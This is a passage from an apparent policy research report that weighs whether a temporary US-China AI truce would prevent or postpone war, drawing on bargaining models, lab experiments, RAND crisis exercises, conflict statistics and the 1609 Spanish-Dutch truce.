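Inspectors checking the ships that a treaty limits can also see other ships in the same shipyard. The problem is worse for data centres, because companies, ministries and armed forces use the same buildings. Checking what a data centre is computing could reveal a developer's methods, and a rival could use a list of sites to choose targets. *When the World's at Stake*, a commentary on the defence website War on the Rocks, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI and adds that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. If an AI race could give one side a lasting monopoly, neither may be willing to settle for parity. That objection would hold even with perfect inspections, because it concerns how much each side thinks it could win.

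Rivals have sometimes reached agreements despite this problem. According to New Books Network (2026), a podcast publisher, Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or unrest, can make arms control possible. A change of leader also makes old promises less reliable, as in Japan after 1930, so political change can help end a truce as well as start one.

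### How long a suspicious rival waits

In the example, the declining side attacks as soon as q passes a fixed threshold. Real governments watch a rival's programme for years and revise their suspicions as reports come in. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models this for a state that is trying to build nuclear weapons while a stronger state watches. The programme has to pass two stages. It may pass a stage in any period, but nobody can predict when. The stronger state sometimes gets an accurate report of which stage the programme has reached, but often gets no report.

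Without a deal, the builder always continues its programme, since with the weapon it would get better terms. The observer attacks only if the shift in power is large enough and the losses from war are small enough. Even then, it tolerates the programme at first, and attacks when it learns that the programme has reached the second stage or when it has gone too long without news. An attack for lack of news can be a mistake, because the programme may still be at the first stage.

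Their formula for the observer's suspicion shows roughly how fast it can rise. If the programme has a 30 per cent chance per period of passing the first stage and a 10 per cent chance of completing the second, the observer should think it 47 per cent likely that the programme has reached the second stage after two periods without news, and 77 per cent likely after five. If the chance of completing the second stage is 50 per cent, suspicion never rises above about 43 per cent, however long the silence lasts. A programme that had reached the second stage would probably have finished by then, and the observer would know, because Bas and Coe assume that everyone sees a successful bomb at once. A company or government could keep a finished AI system to itself. The observer could then take no reassurance from silence, and suspicion could go on rising whether the chance of completion was 10 or 50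 per cent.

In the model, a truce that slows development only a little makes war more likely, because the date of attack stays the same and the programme is less likely to finish before it. A big slowdown generally makes the observer wait longer before attacking, so war becomes less likely and the programme more likely to succeed in the end. This suggests that a mild cap on training runs could be worse for peace than either a severe cap or none, at least between rivals who would fight to stop each other.

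In the model, better monitoring generally reduces mistaken wars, because the observer is less often unsure how far a programme has advanced. But it can still increase the total number of wars, because the observer catches more programmes that really have advanced. Bas and Coe note that delaying programmes or monitoring them better may even encourage the spread of nuclear weapons. These results are for rivals with no agreement. Under a truce, inspectors can also deter cheating, which is the main argument for having them.

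Bas and Coe tested the model on past nuclear programmes, using American intelligence estimates of how many years each was from a bomb. They counted a programme as near success if the low end of the most likely range was four years or less. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (2017) reports that, across 219 peacetime cases, the likelihood of a preventive attack was about 6 per cent when success seemed near and 1.9 per cent when it seemed further off. Governments were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near.

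The pattern fits the theory, but those percentages imply four to thirteen attacks in all, so coding a few cases differently could change the gap substantially. Some of the coding depends on judgement. Bas and Coe add the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, for example, but leave out the 1993 and 1998 strikes on Iraq because they see them as punishment. They also use American estimates to stand in for what other potential attackers believed. They report that the results hold without the cases with the most tentative evidence, Libya and Iran after 2000.

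But even when a rival seemed close to the bomb, about 94% of cases passed without an attack. Most governments in this position evidently thought war would do them too much harm, or that the shift in power was too small to fight over.

### What governments learn, and why they choose fixed terms

A government may fear a shift in power that will never come. Suppose the declining side thinks AI might raise its rival's chance of winning a war from 0.4 to 0.6 next period, and that otherwise nothing will change. By the same calculation as for secret progress, it attacks at once if it thinks the probability of that shift is above about 28 per cent. If a truce gives it time to learn whether the shift is coming before it can happen, it attacks only if the shift is real.

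| Chance, in its view, that the shift is real | Best peace without a truce | War without a truce | War after a truce that settles the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | no | 10% likely |
| 20% | 0.51 | no | 20% likely |
| 40% | 0.48 | yes | 40% likely |
| 80% | 0.41 | yes | 80% likely |

The last column assumes that these beliefs are right on average. Learning lowers the risk of war most when the declining side is already frightened enough to attack. When that side is fairly relaxed, a truce that reveals whether the danger is real makes war more likely, because the government may learn that it is real while it can still attack. Without the truce, it would have accepted the risk and, one time in five or ten, lost ground peacefully.

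Governments may also learn very little from a complete freeze. If nobody trains larger systems, nobody finds out what they can do, and the fears that led to the truce could still be there when it expires. Governments would learn more from small, supervised experiments, but these would also bring both sides closer to the capability they are worried about.

This kind of uncertainty is a common reason for states to prefer temporary agreements. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, argues that a fixed term works as insurance. States can't foresee how an agreement will turn out for them, and some would refuse to sign if they thought circumstances might turn it against them. A fixed term limits that risk and sets a date to renegotiate. She expects fixed terms to be more common where uncertainty is greater, and tests this on a random sample of agreements.

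Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, reports that the typical agreement in her sample has a finite duration, as do over 80 per cent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. This finding contradicts the common view in international relations that states make their commitments believable by binding themselves.

AI is uncertain enough for this reasoning to apply, which suggests that Washington and Beijing would find a truce of a few years much easier to sign than a permanent ban. But the truce might still end dangerously. When a trade agreement lapses, firms lose money and negotiators meet again, whereas the end date that made an AI truce acceptable would also give a frightened government a deadline for deciding whether to attack. A truce that renews every year unless one party gives notice has no such date, but governments would then face the same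 decision when either side gave notice.

### When a deal is possible at all

This assumes that the rivals can agree on a truce in the first place. In 2018 Bas and Coe asked when a state building nuclear weapons and a state observing it can make a deal to stop the programme. They conclude that a deal is possible only if the alternative is a damaging conflict, because both sides must gain from the deal and their gain comes from avoiding that damage. If the observer would tolerate the finished weapon anyway, a deal would avoid no damage, and the builder continues the programme.

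In their theory, deals are most likely early, when the programme is rudimentary and the threat of sanctions is enough to enforce a deal, or late, when the observer believes the programme is close to success and can credibly threaten immediate attack. Deals are unlikely in between, presumably because success is near enough to make cheating tempting but not near enough to make the threat of attack believable.

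A late deal has to be more generous than an early one, even though the threat behind it is harsher. A builder that expects a better offer once its programme has advanced therefore has a reason to refuse an early deal and keep building. Bas and Coe report that the historical record of deals over nuclear programmes supports these predictions. But the record is short, and one of the tests in their 2016 study used only 22 episodes, many of them involving programmes that never led to a deal.

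Plan A, which would pause AI at the level of top human experts in 2035, would count as a late deal. By then both sides could see what was at stake, and the threat of conflict would be at its most believable. But a government that expected such a deal would have less reason to accept limits now, since a stronger AI programme might win it better terms in 2035.

The comparison with Bas and Coe's model is loose, because the model has one state building the weapon and another that already has it, while the United States and China would each be building AI and watching the other build it. Each would limit its own work in exchange for limits on the other's, rather than compensating the other for staying behind, and each would want to hold the stronger position when bargaining began.

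## Laboratory experiments and crisis exercises

In Fearon's model, the declining side attacks whenever the shift in power makes war the better option. Real people may be more cautious or more spiteful, or may find ways to settle that the model leaves out. Researchers have tested this by paying students to bargain while one side's odds of winning a fight fall. RAND, an American research institute, has run exercises in which participants advise the president during an imagined AI crisis.

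### Bargaining while the odds shift

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, had 470 students in Nanjing play 20 rounds of a game. In each round, a rising player and a declining player had 10 tokens to divide in the first stage and another 10 in the second. The rising player made an offer in each stage, and the declining player either accepted it or fought. A fight ended the round, and the winner took all 20 tokens, including any already divided. Each player paid 5 tokens for fighting. The declining player had an 80 per cent chance of winning in the first stage but only 30 per cent in the second.

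Fighting at once was therefore worth 11 tokens on average to the declining player (80 per cent of 20, minus 5). Peace was worth at most 10, because the rising player could hand over all the tokens in the first stage but had no reason to share any in the second, since a fight would then be worth only 1 token to the declining player. A declining player who cared only about average winnings would always attack in the first stage, but the students attacked 56.6 per cent of the time.

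Abbink and colleagues also ran six variations on this baseline game:

| Version | Participants | Predicted attacks | Actual attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 100% | 56.6% |
| Declining player's odds start at 70% | 80 | 0% | 41.0% |
| Rising player's promises are binding | 70 | 0% | 44.3% |
| Players can chat before each round | 80 | 100% | 28.9% |
| Same partner for all 20 rounds | 80 | 100% | 37.4% |
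| Fighting costs 9 tokens | 40 | 0% | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | 40 | 100% | 71.8% |

A smaller shift in power, binding promises and costlier fighting all reduced attacks, but by much less than the theory predicts. Small stakes probably explain part of the gap. In the baseline game, a student who attacked instead of accepting the best possible offer gained, on average, a fifth of a yuan, or about three US cents, and ran a one-in-five risk of losing the fight. A little caution or a sense of fairness could outweigh that gain. The students attacked more often when fighting was cheap enough that attacking was worth one yuan more than the best offer. These percentages come from students playing for a few yuan and are no guide to how often states attack.

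Declining players also sometimes attacked when accepting an offer was worth more than fighting. When their odds started at 70 per cent, a fight was worth 9 tokens, yet they attacked a quarter of the time when offered all 10. That offer beat fighting by 5 per cent of the total prize. The previous section's staged timetable for ending a truce beats fighting by only half a per cent of the prize at its first step, so a real timetable would need a larger margin.

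### Compensation, promises and talk

Compensation helped more than it should have in theory. No offer in the baseline game was large enough to make peace the better choice, but declining players attacked 69.3 per cent of the time when offered fewer than 9 tokens and 46.8 per cent when offered all 10. Ten tokens is half of everything at stake in a round, and some players may have accepted it as a fair share. (The researchers did not assign offers at random, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the differences between versions of the game.)

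Rising players seem to have understood the problem, since they offered all 10 tokens in more than half of the baseline rounds. Once they were stronger, they offered an average of about half a token, as a declining state would fear.

In each round the rising player also announced an offer for the second stage. When the offer was not binding, announcing it had no effect on attacks. When the computer enforced it, attacks fell from 56.6 to 44.3 per cent. They might have fallen further if rising players had promised more. In 42 per cent of rounds the two offers totalled less than the 11 tokens that a fight was worth. Declining players attacked in about 60 per cent of those rounds, compared with 32 per cent of rounds in which the offers reached 11.

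With binding promises, the declining players earned more and the rising players earned about the same as before, although the rising players should have benefited most. A rising state that expected this result would have little reason to look for ways to bind itself.

Two minutes of free conversation before each round reduced attacks more than binding promises did, although nothing enforced what the players said. Many pairs settled on an even split, either 10 tokens now and none later or 5 in each stage. Students dividing 20 tokens can easily see what an even split is. The United States and China have no equally obvious even split of chips, data centres and AI models, so talks might help them less.

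Fighting nearly disappeared, with attacks falling to 7.8 per cent, only when it cost 9 tokens and the rising player offered everything in the first stage. Across all offers in this version, attacks came close to zero only in the later rounds, after declining players had punished low offers and rising players had learned to make better ones. Governments would not have practice rounds to learn this.

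### When a longer future makes attacks more likely

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested Fearon's condition for preventive war with 72 students. The rising player's chance of winning a fight was 30 per cent in the first period and 70 per cent in every later one, and fighting cost each player a fifth of one period's prize. After each period the computer decided at random whether the pair would continue, with a 70 per cent chance for half of the students and a 30 per cent chance for the other half. Fearon's condition predicts attacks in the 70 per cent group and peace in the other, because a player who will probably never face the stronger rival has little to fear from it.

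The students played everyone else in their session once in each of two runs. In the first run, it made no real difference whether the future was likely to be long or short. In the second, declining players attacked 63 per cent of the time when it was likely to be long and 51 per cent when it was likely to be short, a gap that chance could plausibly produce. The gap was wider, at 61 against 35 per cent, when the rising player had offered at least 70 per cent of the first prize.

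With practice, players in both experiments moved closer to the theory's predictions, attacking less when fighting was very costly and, in Tingley's game, more when the future was long. Tingley also had students in a game-theory class play either before or after a lecture on repeated games. Those who played after it attacked about 9 percentage points more often, but the estimate is compatible with anything from 5 points fewer to 25 points more.

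Tingley's result seems to conflict with the Nanjing finding that playing the same partner 20 times reduced attacks. But every round in Nanjing began with the original odds, so a declining player who kept the peace was strong again in the next round and could punish a greedy partner. In Tingley's game the odds never moved back. A truce that both sides keep renewing is more like the Nanjing game, because neither side has lost ground when they next negotiate. If the truce ends and one side pulls ahead permanently, the declining side is in the same position as Tingley's players, and the more it cares about the long run, the more reason it has to attack.

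Repeated dealings could also lead to further fighting. Nanjing pairs that had fought in one round were 37 percentage points more likely to fight in the next, although some pairs may have been more prone to fighting throughout.

### Enforcement and threats

*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015) separately tested Fearon's two explanations for war, private information and the commitment problem. The commitment problem sharply increased fighting. When power was shifting, private information made no significant difference.

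Quek's other experiments tested remedies. *Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek, 2013), a doctoral thesis, reports that exogenous, endogenous and inadvertent enforcement each reduced conflict. Roughly, these are enforcement that comes from outside, enforcement that the parties set up themselves, and enforcement that arises as a by-product of something else. For an AI truce, this is a reason to put effort into enforcement as well as the wording of promises.

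Threats worked less well. When Quek tested threats that were costly to make, the players who sent them behaved as the theory predicts, but the players who received them did not. A declining state that threatens to attack if its rival breaks a truce may therefore fail to convince the rival, even if it spends heavily to show resolve.

Abbink and colleagues describe two related experiments. In one, by Kimbrough and Sheremeta, side payments reduced conflict only when they were binding. In the other, players could settle a dispute by tossing a coin, and this sometimes reduced conflict even though either player could reject the result and fight. People may therefore be more willing to honour a lottery than Powell expects states to be.

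### Why none of this tests a truce directly

None of these studies tested a temporary agreement or gave the rising player a chance to stop arming. In the Nanjing game and in Tingley's, the odds shift on a fixed schedule whatever the players do. Abbink and colleagues suggest a version in which a player who gains more today becomes stronger tomorrow. Generous rising players would then slow their own rise, but the researchers expect it to produce more preventive wars overall.

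A small change to the Nanjing game would test a truce. Suppose there are three stages with 10 tokens each, and the declining player's odds stay at 80 per cent for two stages before falling to 30 per cent. Whether the truce keeps the peace then depends on what happens to tokens that the players have already divided:

- If a fight puts all 30 tokens back at stake, as the original rules would, attacking in either of the first two stages is worth 19 tokens. The rising player can offer up to 20 before the odds shift, so peace is possible.
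- If players keep what they have received, the declining player does best to accept the first payment and attack in the second stage, when the truce is about to end. Fighting for the remaining 20 tokens is worth 11, and peace is worth at most 10.

This calculation extends the published game to a version that Abbink and colleagues did not run. It gives the same answer as the earlier example of a deposit held by a third party.

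### Exercises about an AI crisis

Students in these games know the odds exactly, but officials in a crisis over AI would first have to work out whether power was shifting at all. Exercises can show how they might do this. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants act as a committee under a simulated National Security Advisor and recommend a course of action to the American president.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for government support.

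Participants spent much of the discussion on whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought so favoured a more aggressive response, so quick that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. This belief also affected how seriously participants considered measures that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable. An aggressive response need not mean an attack, since many of the measures discussed would speed up American development, such as more investment, looser energy rules and giving AI companies access to classified data.

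By contrast, participants who worried more about AI's danger to humanity than about falling behind China were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants with the same intelligence reports therefore gave opposite advice, depending on what they believed about the technology.

The exercises can't show how strong this effect is, because RAND did not assign beliefs at random. People who already favoured confronting China may also have been more likely to believe in a first-mover advantage. All the participants were advising an American president, so the exercises also can't show how Beijing would see an American decision, or how each side's fear might increase the other's.

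The discussions do suggest that a truce could give the government time to develop the ability to judge quickly whether AGI would give its owner a durable advantage. Participants wanted the government to have this ability, and their advice depended on how much time they thought they had. A truce would reassure participants who expected a first-mover advantage only if they also believed that China was keeping to it.

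A truce might also have to survive an unexplained incident. Robot Insurgency, another scenario in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, begins with a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting on its own. During a truce, an attack like this could look like cover for a breakout, and a government that blamed its rival might retaliate for something the rival hadn't done. The new US-China line for reporting AI incidents could help if each side believed the other's reports.

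## Statistics on power shifts, pacts and ceasefires

Unlike experimenters, researchers who study real wars must infer what each government expected at the time. Historical records can still help show whether states attack rivals they expect to grow stronger, and whether written agreements keep rivals from fighting.

### Expected power shifts

The size of a state's army in a given year doesn't show whether its government feared losing power over the next decade. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) therefore built a statistical model to forecast states' future power. They used the forecasts to estimate each state's chance of winning a later war, then tested whether other states attacked those whose chances were improving. The better a state's expected future chance, the more likely the other state in the pair was to start a war against it, as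 Fearon's model predicts.

Gartzke and Westerwinter reached a similar result with a simpler forecast that extended past trends in military strength. *Relax, Tensors Are Here* (Minhas, Hoff and Ward, 2015) describes their data, about 1.5 million observations of pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. War was more likely to begin where the expected change in relative strength was larger, and much less likely between states with similar interests. If that second result carries over to AI, a truce that didn't reduce hostility between Washington and Beijing would leave much of the danger in place.

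Minhas and colleagues object that this standard method treats every pair of countries as separate evidence. It counts the United States and Canada as one pair and the United States and Mexico as another, although the US government makes decisions in both. When a coalition goes to war, one decision can produce many pairs at war. Ignoring these connections makes chance patterns look real more often than they should. The objection weakens the evidence that expected shifts in power matter, but doesn't show that they have no effect.

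War remains rare even if an expected power shift greatly raises its risk. Suppose 100 wars began in 750,000 pair-years, a chance of 1 in 7,500 for a given pair of countries in a given year. If an expected power shift tripled that chance, it would still be only 1 in 2,500. Most pairs have no reason to fight, so the starting risk for hostile great powers is much higher, but these averages don't show how much higher.

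Both studies also forecast power from past data, so neither could identify a government that expected AI to break the trend. For the same reason, neither can show how much an AI truce would reassure a government by changing its forecasts.

### Allison's sixteen transitions

A much simpler count has had more influence on public debate. In *Destined for War* (2017), the American political scientist Graham Allison identified 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. The choice of cases makes it unsafe to infer from this a 75 per cent chance of war between the United States and China.

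Great powers fought each other often between 1500 and 1945, whether or not one was overtaking the other. Allison's count of twelve wars therefore means little without the same figure for great powers whose relative strength was stable, which he doesn't provide. The count also depends on how one divides history into cases. The Second World War counts as two of the twelve wars, one for Germany's rise and one for Japan's, and merging or splitting other cases could raise or lower the percentage.

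The criterion for including cases is also open to question. Kim and Morrow argued in 1992 that the moment when a rising state catches up is not special. If both sides foresee a shift, it should affect the rising state's demands in the same way whether it ends at 70, 100 or 130 per cent of the declining state's strength. On that view, a list of states that threatened to overtake a leader would leave out many comparable shifts, including any that passed peacefully.

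Not all twelve wars were preventive. Japan struck first against Russia in 1904 and against the United States in 1941, and Allison counts Japan as the rising power both times. Nuclear weapons may also have made war less likely. Of the 14 cases that began before 1945, 12 ended in war, while the two later ones, the Cold War and the rise of reunified Germany, did not.

The count also covers long periods. If a typical transition lasted 50 years, a 75 per cent chance of war over the whole transition would mean about 2.7 per cent a year, or 13 per cent over a five-year truce. Even if Allison's figure is right, it does not show that war is likely in any particular year.

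### Attacks that governments could have made

Nuclear programmes offer a closer test, because the rival's fear is easier to identify and historians can count the attacks. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* finds that states targeted nuclear sites in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times between 1941 and about 2012. Most of these attacks came during wars that had started for other reasons. The exceptions were Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and American strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, which Britain joined in 1998. The count ends before the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025.

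Governments have considered and abandoned more attacks on nuclear programmes than they have carried out in peacetime. India weighed a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant several times in the 1980s, and once called it off at the last minute. In Bas and Coe's data, too, most programmes that seemed close to a bomb were not attacked.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) identifies the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked nuclear programs or seriously considered it, and examines what distinguished them. An attack, or serious consideration of one, was more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict. The coefficient is 2.8 with a standard error of 1.0, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but on the model's scale it could plausibly be a third as large or two-thirds larger. Fox and colleagues reran the original data and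 code in 2020 and got the same figure, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test the choice of cases.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also conclude that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation deters states from attacking. But in Fuhrmann's own account of individual cases, Indian officials feared condemnation, and American officials thought the consequences of attacking China or North Korea would be too severe. The statistical result may differ from the cases partly because the data include strikes that governments only considered, so a government that planned a raid and then dropped it for fear of war can still be counted as interested in attacking.

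Past strikes on nuclear facilities give little basis for estimating how often one nuclear power, such as the United States or China, would attack another's data centres. All the states without nuclear weapons whose facilities were struck were non-democracies, and Iraq and Syria each had one main facility whose loss would delay the whole programme. Governments have considered striking nuclear-armed states, but the only attempt that Fuhrmann records is Iraq's in 1991, when it fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed.

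### Why some large shifts pass peacefully

Military alliances can shift power as much as a weapons programme can, and other states often anticipate them. Yet *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation* (Benson and Smith, 2021), which surveys wars from 1817 to 2007, finds little evidence of preventive strikes to stop an expected alliance. Beijing's 1954 attack on islands held by the Chinese Nationalists may be an exception, since many scholars think it was meant to block an alliance between Taiwan and the United States. The survey is qualitative and covers only this motive for preventive war, so it doesn't show that preventive wars in general are rare.

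Their explanation is a model in which two states try to form an alliance against a third. In any period the alliance comes into force with probability r. Until it does, the third state can attack to stop it, and the allies can offer concessions to keep the peace. In the terms of this report's worked example, suppose fighting is worth 0.5 to the threatened state before the alliance and 0.3 after it, with a discount factor of 0.9. The allies can then buy peace as long as r is below about 28 per cent. Above that, no concession is large enough, and the threatened state attacks unless the alliance comes into force first, so the chance of war is 1 − r:

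| Chance per period that the shift is completed | Chance of war |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0 |
| 30% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% |

War is rare in this model because the allies either limit the alliance and compensate the rival for accepting it, or bring it into force before anyone can attack. In 1990, for example, the Soviet Union accepted a united Germany in NATO in return for large loans, limits on troops and time to withdraw its own forces.

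If AI worked the same way, slowing a very fast power shift could raise the risk of war. A truce that cut the chance of completion from 90 to 50 per cent per period would raise the chance of war from 10 to 50 per cent, because it would give the rival time to attack. A truce that cut the chance of completion to 25 per cent would make peace possible. Like Fearon's model, this one assumes that everyone knows how large the shift will be.

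The model also shows why data on past shifts can mislead. States that foresee an attack may choose smaller or slower shifts, or none. Debs and Monteiro describe this deterrent effect for arms programmes in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*. The most provocative shifts then never happen, so a statistician who studies only the shifts that happened will underestimate how dangerous the others would have been.

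### How selection distorts the record of truces

Comparisons between pairs of states with and without agreements can also be biased in either direction, because both hostile and calm pairs sign agreements.

The scenarios below use 200 invented pairs of states. Half are hostile, each with a 10 per cent chance of war over five years, and half are calm, each with a 1 per cent chance. In every scenario, 100 pairs sign a truce.

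| Scenario | War among pairs that signed | War among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Truce halves the risk; 80 of the signers are hostile | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Truce has no effect; 20 of the signers are hostile | 2.8% | 8.2% |

An effective truce appears to make war more likely in the first scenario, and an ineffective one appears to cut the risk by two-thirds in the second.

Researchers can correct for this if they can measure how hostile each pair was before it signed. They can compare military strength, distance and past disputes, but they can't observe intentions directly. Campbell (2019), in *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances*, shows how much this can matter for the claim, accepted by many scholars, that defensive alliances deter attack. Campbell points out that unmeasured factors such as an aggressor's intentions and an ally's reliability affect both whether states form an alliance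 and whether someone attacks them.

To allow for this, Campbell estimated alliance and conflict together and let their unmeasured causes overlap. The deterrent effect disappeared, and alliances did not provoke conflict either. The method requires a variable that affects conflict only by influencing whether states ally. Such variables are hard to find, so the result is open to challenge, but it is a reason to distrust any study of agreements that doesn't account for why states chose to sign.

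### Non-aggression pacts

Non-aggression pacts are promises by rivals not to attack each other. In 2010 the political scientists Michaela Mattes and Greg Vonnahme studied 75 of them, limited to states with some real potential to fight. They found that pacts made militarised conflict between the signatories less likely, but that the effect weakened over time. They attribute the lower risk to publicity, since a government that breaks a public promise loses standing abroad and perhaps at home.

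Lanoszka (2025), in *Non-aggression pacts*, lists other studies that found no effect, including an earlier one by Mattes and Brett Ashley Leeds, and some that found more conflict among signatories. Mattes and Vonnahme think that rivals sign to manage a continuing rivalry, while Yonatan Lupu and Paul Poast think that they sign once the rivalry is over, to convince other countries that it is. These are the two kinds of selection in the invented example, so the direction of the error in the raw comparison depends on which motive is correct.

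Lanoszka blames much of the disagreement on what researchers count as a pact. Lupu and Poast's list has 137 agreements, but only 29 are non-aggression pacts by name. Fifteen are peace treaties or attempted ceasefires, and many are friendship treaties between newly independent states. Of the 29 pacts, 22 date from 1925 to 1941, 12 included the Soviet Union, and 6 included Nazi Germany. Lanoszka argues that these two governments used the pacts to appear peaceful and to keep their enemies divided until they themselves were ready to fight.

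If that is right, an average over all pacts mixes treaties between states that had no wish to fight with treaties that a future attacker signed to gain time. Neither kind shows what a sincere truce between rivals would achieve. The lists also omit pacts that governments discussed but never signed, which might have been the hardest cases. Mattes and Vonnahme's narrower sample avoids some of these problems but still depends heavily on interwar Europe.

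The finding that the effect fades seems plausible for other agreements, because a promise binds less once the leaders who made it have left office. But a non-aggression pact forbids attack and lets both sides arm, while an AI truce would limit what each side builds and might not forbid attack. The two could complement each other, and the pact might help most when the truce is about to expire.

### Ceasefire terms and outside pressure

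In *Scraps of Paper*, Fortna (2003) used 48 ceasefires in wars between states after 1945 to test whether a ceasefire's terms affect how long peace lasts. Strong agreements might simply be reached where peace would have lasted anyway, so Fortna controlled for the decisiveness of victory, the cost of the war, the two sides' relative strength and other factors affecting the chance of renewed fighting.

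Stronger agreements still went with longer peace. The measures that mattered included demilitarised zones, explicit third-party guarantees, peacekeeping, and joint commissions to resolve disputes. These make a surprise attack harder, reduce uncertainty about the other side's intentions, or stop accidents from escalating.

Some of these measures have counterparts in AI. Placing data centres in third countries, as Plan A proposes, would put each side's means of getting ahead within the other's reach, as a demilitarised zone does. A joint commission could investigate a suspicious training run before either government acted on it. Third-party guarantees have no good counterpart, because no other state is strong enough to punish the United States or China for breaking a truce.

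In *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005), Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen argue that each side learns how strong it is by fighting, and that peace lasts when both sides reach the same conclusion. If outsiders force a ceasefire before then, a side that still expects to win has a reason to resume the war. Werner and Yuen found that ceasefires made under third-party pressure were significantly more likely to fail, and that ceasefires lasted longer after wars with consistent battle results. After accounting for these factors, they found little evidence that strong agreements help.

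So Fortna's result holds with Fortna's own controls but not with Werner and Yuen's. With only dozens of ceasefires to study, a few coding decisions or an extra control can change a conclusion. The finding about outside pressure also has a selection problem, because outsiders press hardest where the war is most dangerous and hardest to end. Even so, it counts against a truce that one government accepts only because its allies insist. If that government still expects to win the AI race, it still has a reason to break the truce.

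### Short peace, later relapse

Of these studies, Kyle Beardsley's *Agreement without Peace?* (2008) comes closest to addressing whether a truce postpones war. It finds that international crises with a mediator were more likely to end in a formal agreement and less likely to flare up again soon afterwards. In the longer run, peace after mediation was more fragile than peace without it, particularly when the mediator had used leverage such as threats or promises of aid. Beardsley argues that this happens because mediators create incentives for peace that weaken when the mediators lose interest, while the dispute itself remains.

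Mediators tend to enter the hardest crises, which could explain the later relapses. This explains the early calm less well, because the hardest crises should also flare up again soonest. Calm followed by relapse is therefore better evidence that mediation has some effect than a simple difference in how many crises recur would be.

An AI truce that behaved like mediation would carry a different risk from one that behaved like a pact. Take the 2 per cent yearly chance of war that this report used earlier to illustrate continued racing, and suppose an agreement halves it for five years:

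| What happens in years 6 to 10 | Chance of war over ten years |
|---|---|
| Risk returns to 2% a year, as when a pact's effect fades | 14.0% |
| Risk rises to 3% a year, as in a relapse | 18.3% |
| No agreement: 2% a year throughout | 18.3% |

The agreement still prevents some wars if its benefit only fades, but the gain vanishes if the risk afterwards rises one percentage point above its old level. These numbers are invented to illustrate why it matters whether the risk returns to its earlier level or exceeds it.

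None of these studies estimates how the risk of war changes as a known end date approaches, so they don't measure the jump in danger that the theory predicts at expiry. Some pacts had fixed terms, such as the ten-year declaration that Germany and Poland signed in 1934, but the studies group them with other kinds of agreements. The pacts and ceasefires also didn't stop a technology from advancing while they lasted. The statistics support the idea that rivals' fear of decline makes war more likely, and give weaker support to the idea that well-designed agreements help.

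## Truces during earlier power transitions

In April 1609 Spain and the Dutch Republic agreed to a twelve-year truce, and they went back to war when it expired in April 1621. Ministers' papers sometimes show what governments thought as an end date approached, which averages over dozens of pacts can't. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 also had a fixed term, and like an AI truce they limited what rivals could build. The Munich agreement of 1938 had no end date, but some scholars think Britain signed it to gain time.

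The relevant questions for each truce are who expected to gain, what each side did with the time, what happened when the truce ended, and whether war would have come sooner without it.

### The Twelve Years' Truce

The Dutch had been in revolt against the Spanish crown since the 1560s, and by 1607 both sides were running out of money. Spain's general, Spinola, had won ground, but a Dutch fleet had beaten the Spanish at Gibraltar and the crown had gone bankrupt. The truce stopped the fighting but left Dutch independence unsettled. According to a HistoryNet review of Paul Allen's book about Spanish strategy in these years, Spanish leaders wanted peace so that the monarchy could rebuild and stockpile its military resources, and it largely did.

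Spain recovered its strength during the truce but still lost ground to the Dutch, who gained more. Israel (1977), in *A Conflict of Empires*, describes how the truce opened Spain and Portugal to Dutch ships, which came to dominate the trade in grain, copper and naval stores from the Baltic to the south. Much of the silver that left Spain went to Holland and paid for more ships. In Asia the Dutch took several possessions from Portugal, which then belonged to the Spanish crown, and by 1621 they handled more than twice as much pepper as the Portuguese. They also had the world's largest navy and the only standing army in Europe that came close to Spain's.

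From 1618 four royal councils in Madrid debated what to do, and almost everyone preferred war to renewing the truce on the old terms. Some officers advised that Spain should only pretend to want a new truce. One official, Georges de Henin, argued that Spain should avoid war under any circumstances so that it could deal with its internal problems. The most influential minister dismissed him as well-meaning but confused.

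Ministers blamed the truce for the Dutch boom mainly because the two coincided, but Dutch trade might have grown anyway. Still, the return of war hurt it. Shipping timber from Norway to Holland cost much more in 1625 than in 1621, and the cost rose by at least another half over the next twenty years. That suggests peace had been worth a good deal to Dutch merchants, though not to all of them. The province of Zeeland had stagnated during the truce, and some people there looked forward to raiding Spanish ships.

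Spain offered to renew the truce if the Dutch would allow their Catholic minority to worship freely, reopen the Scheldt, whose closure had ruined the port of Antwerp, and withdraw from the East and West Indies. Israel thinks the religious demand mattered least. The other two would have undone the previous twelve years' shift in power. In theory, a rising side that expects an attack when a truce expires does better to renew it, but that assumes renewal would only preserve the balance of power, which Spain's terms would not have done. The merchants of Holland had the most to lose from war, but they would also have borne most of the losses from accepting those terms.

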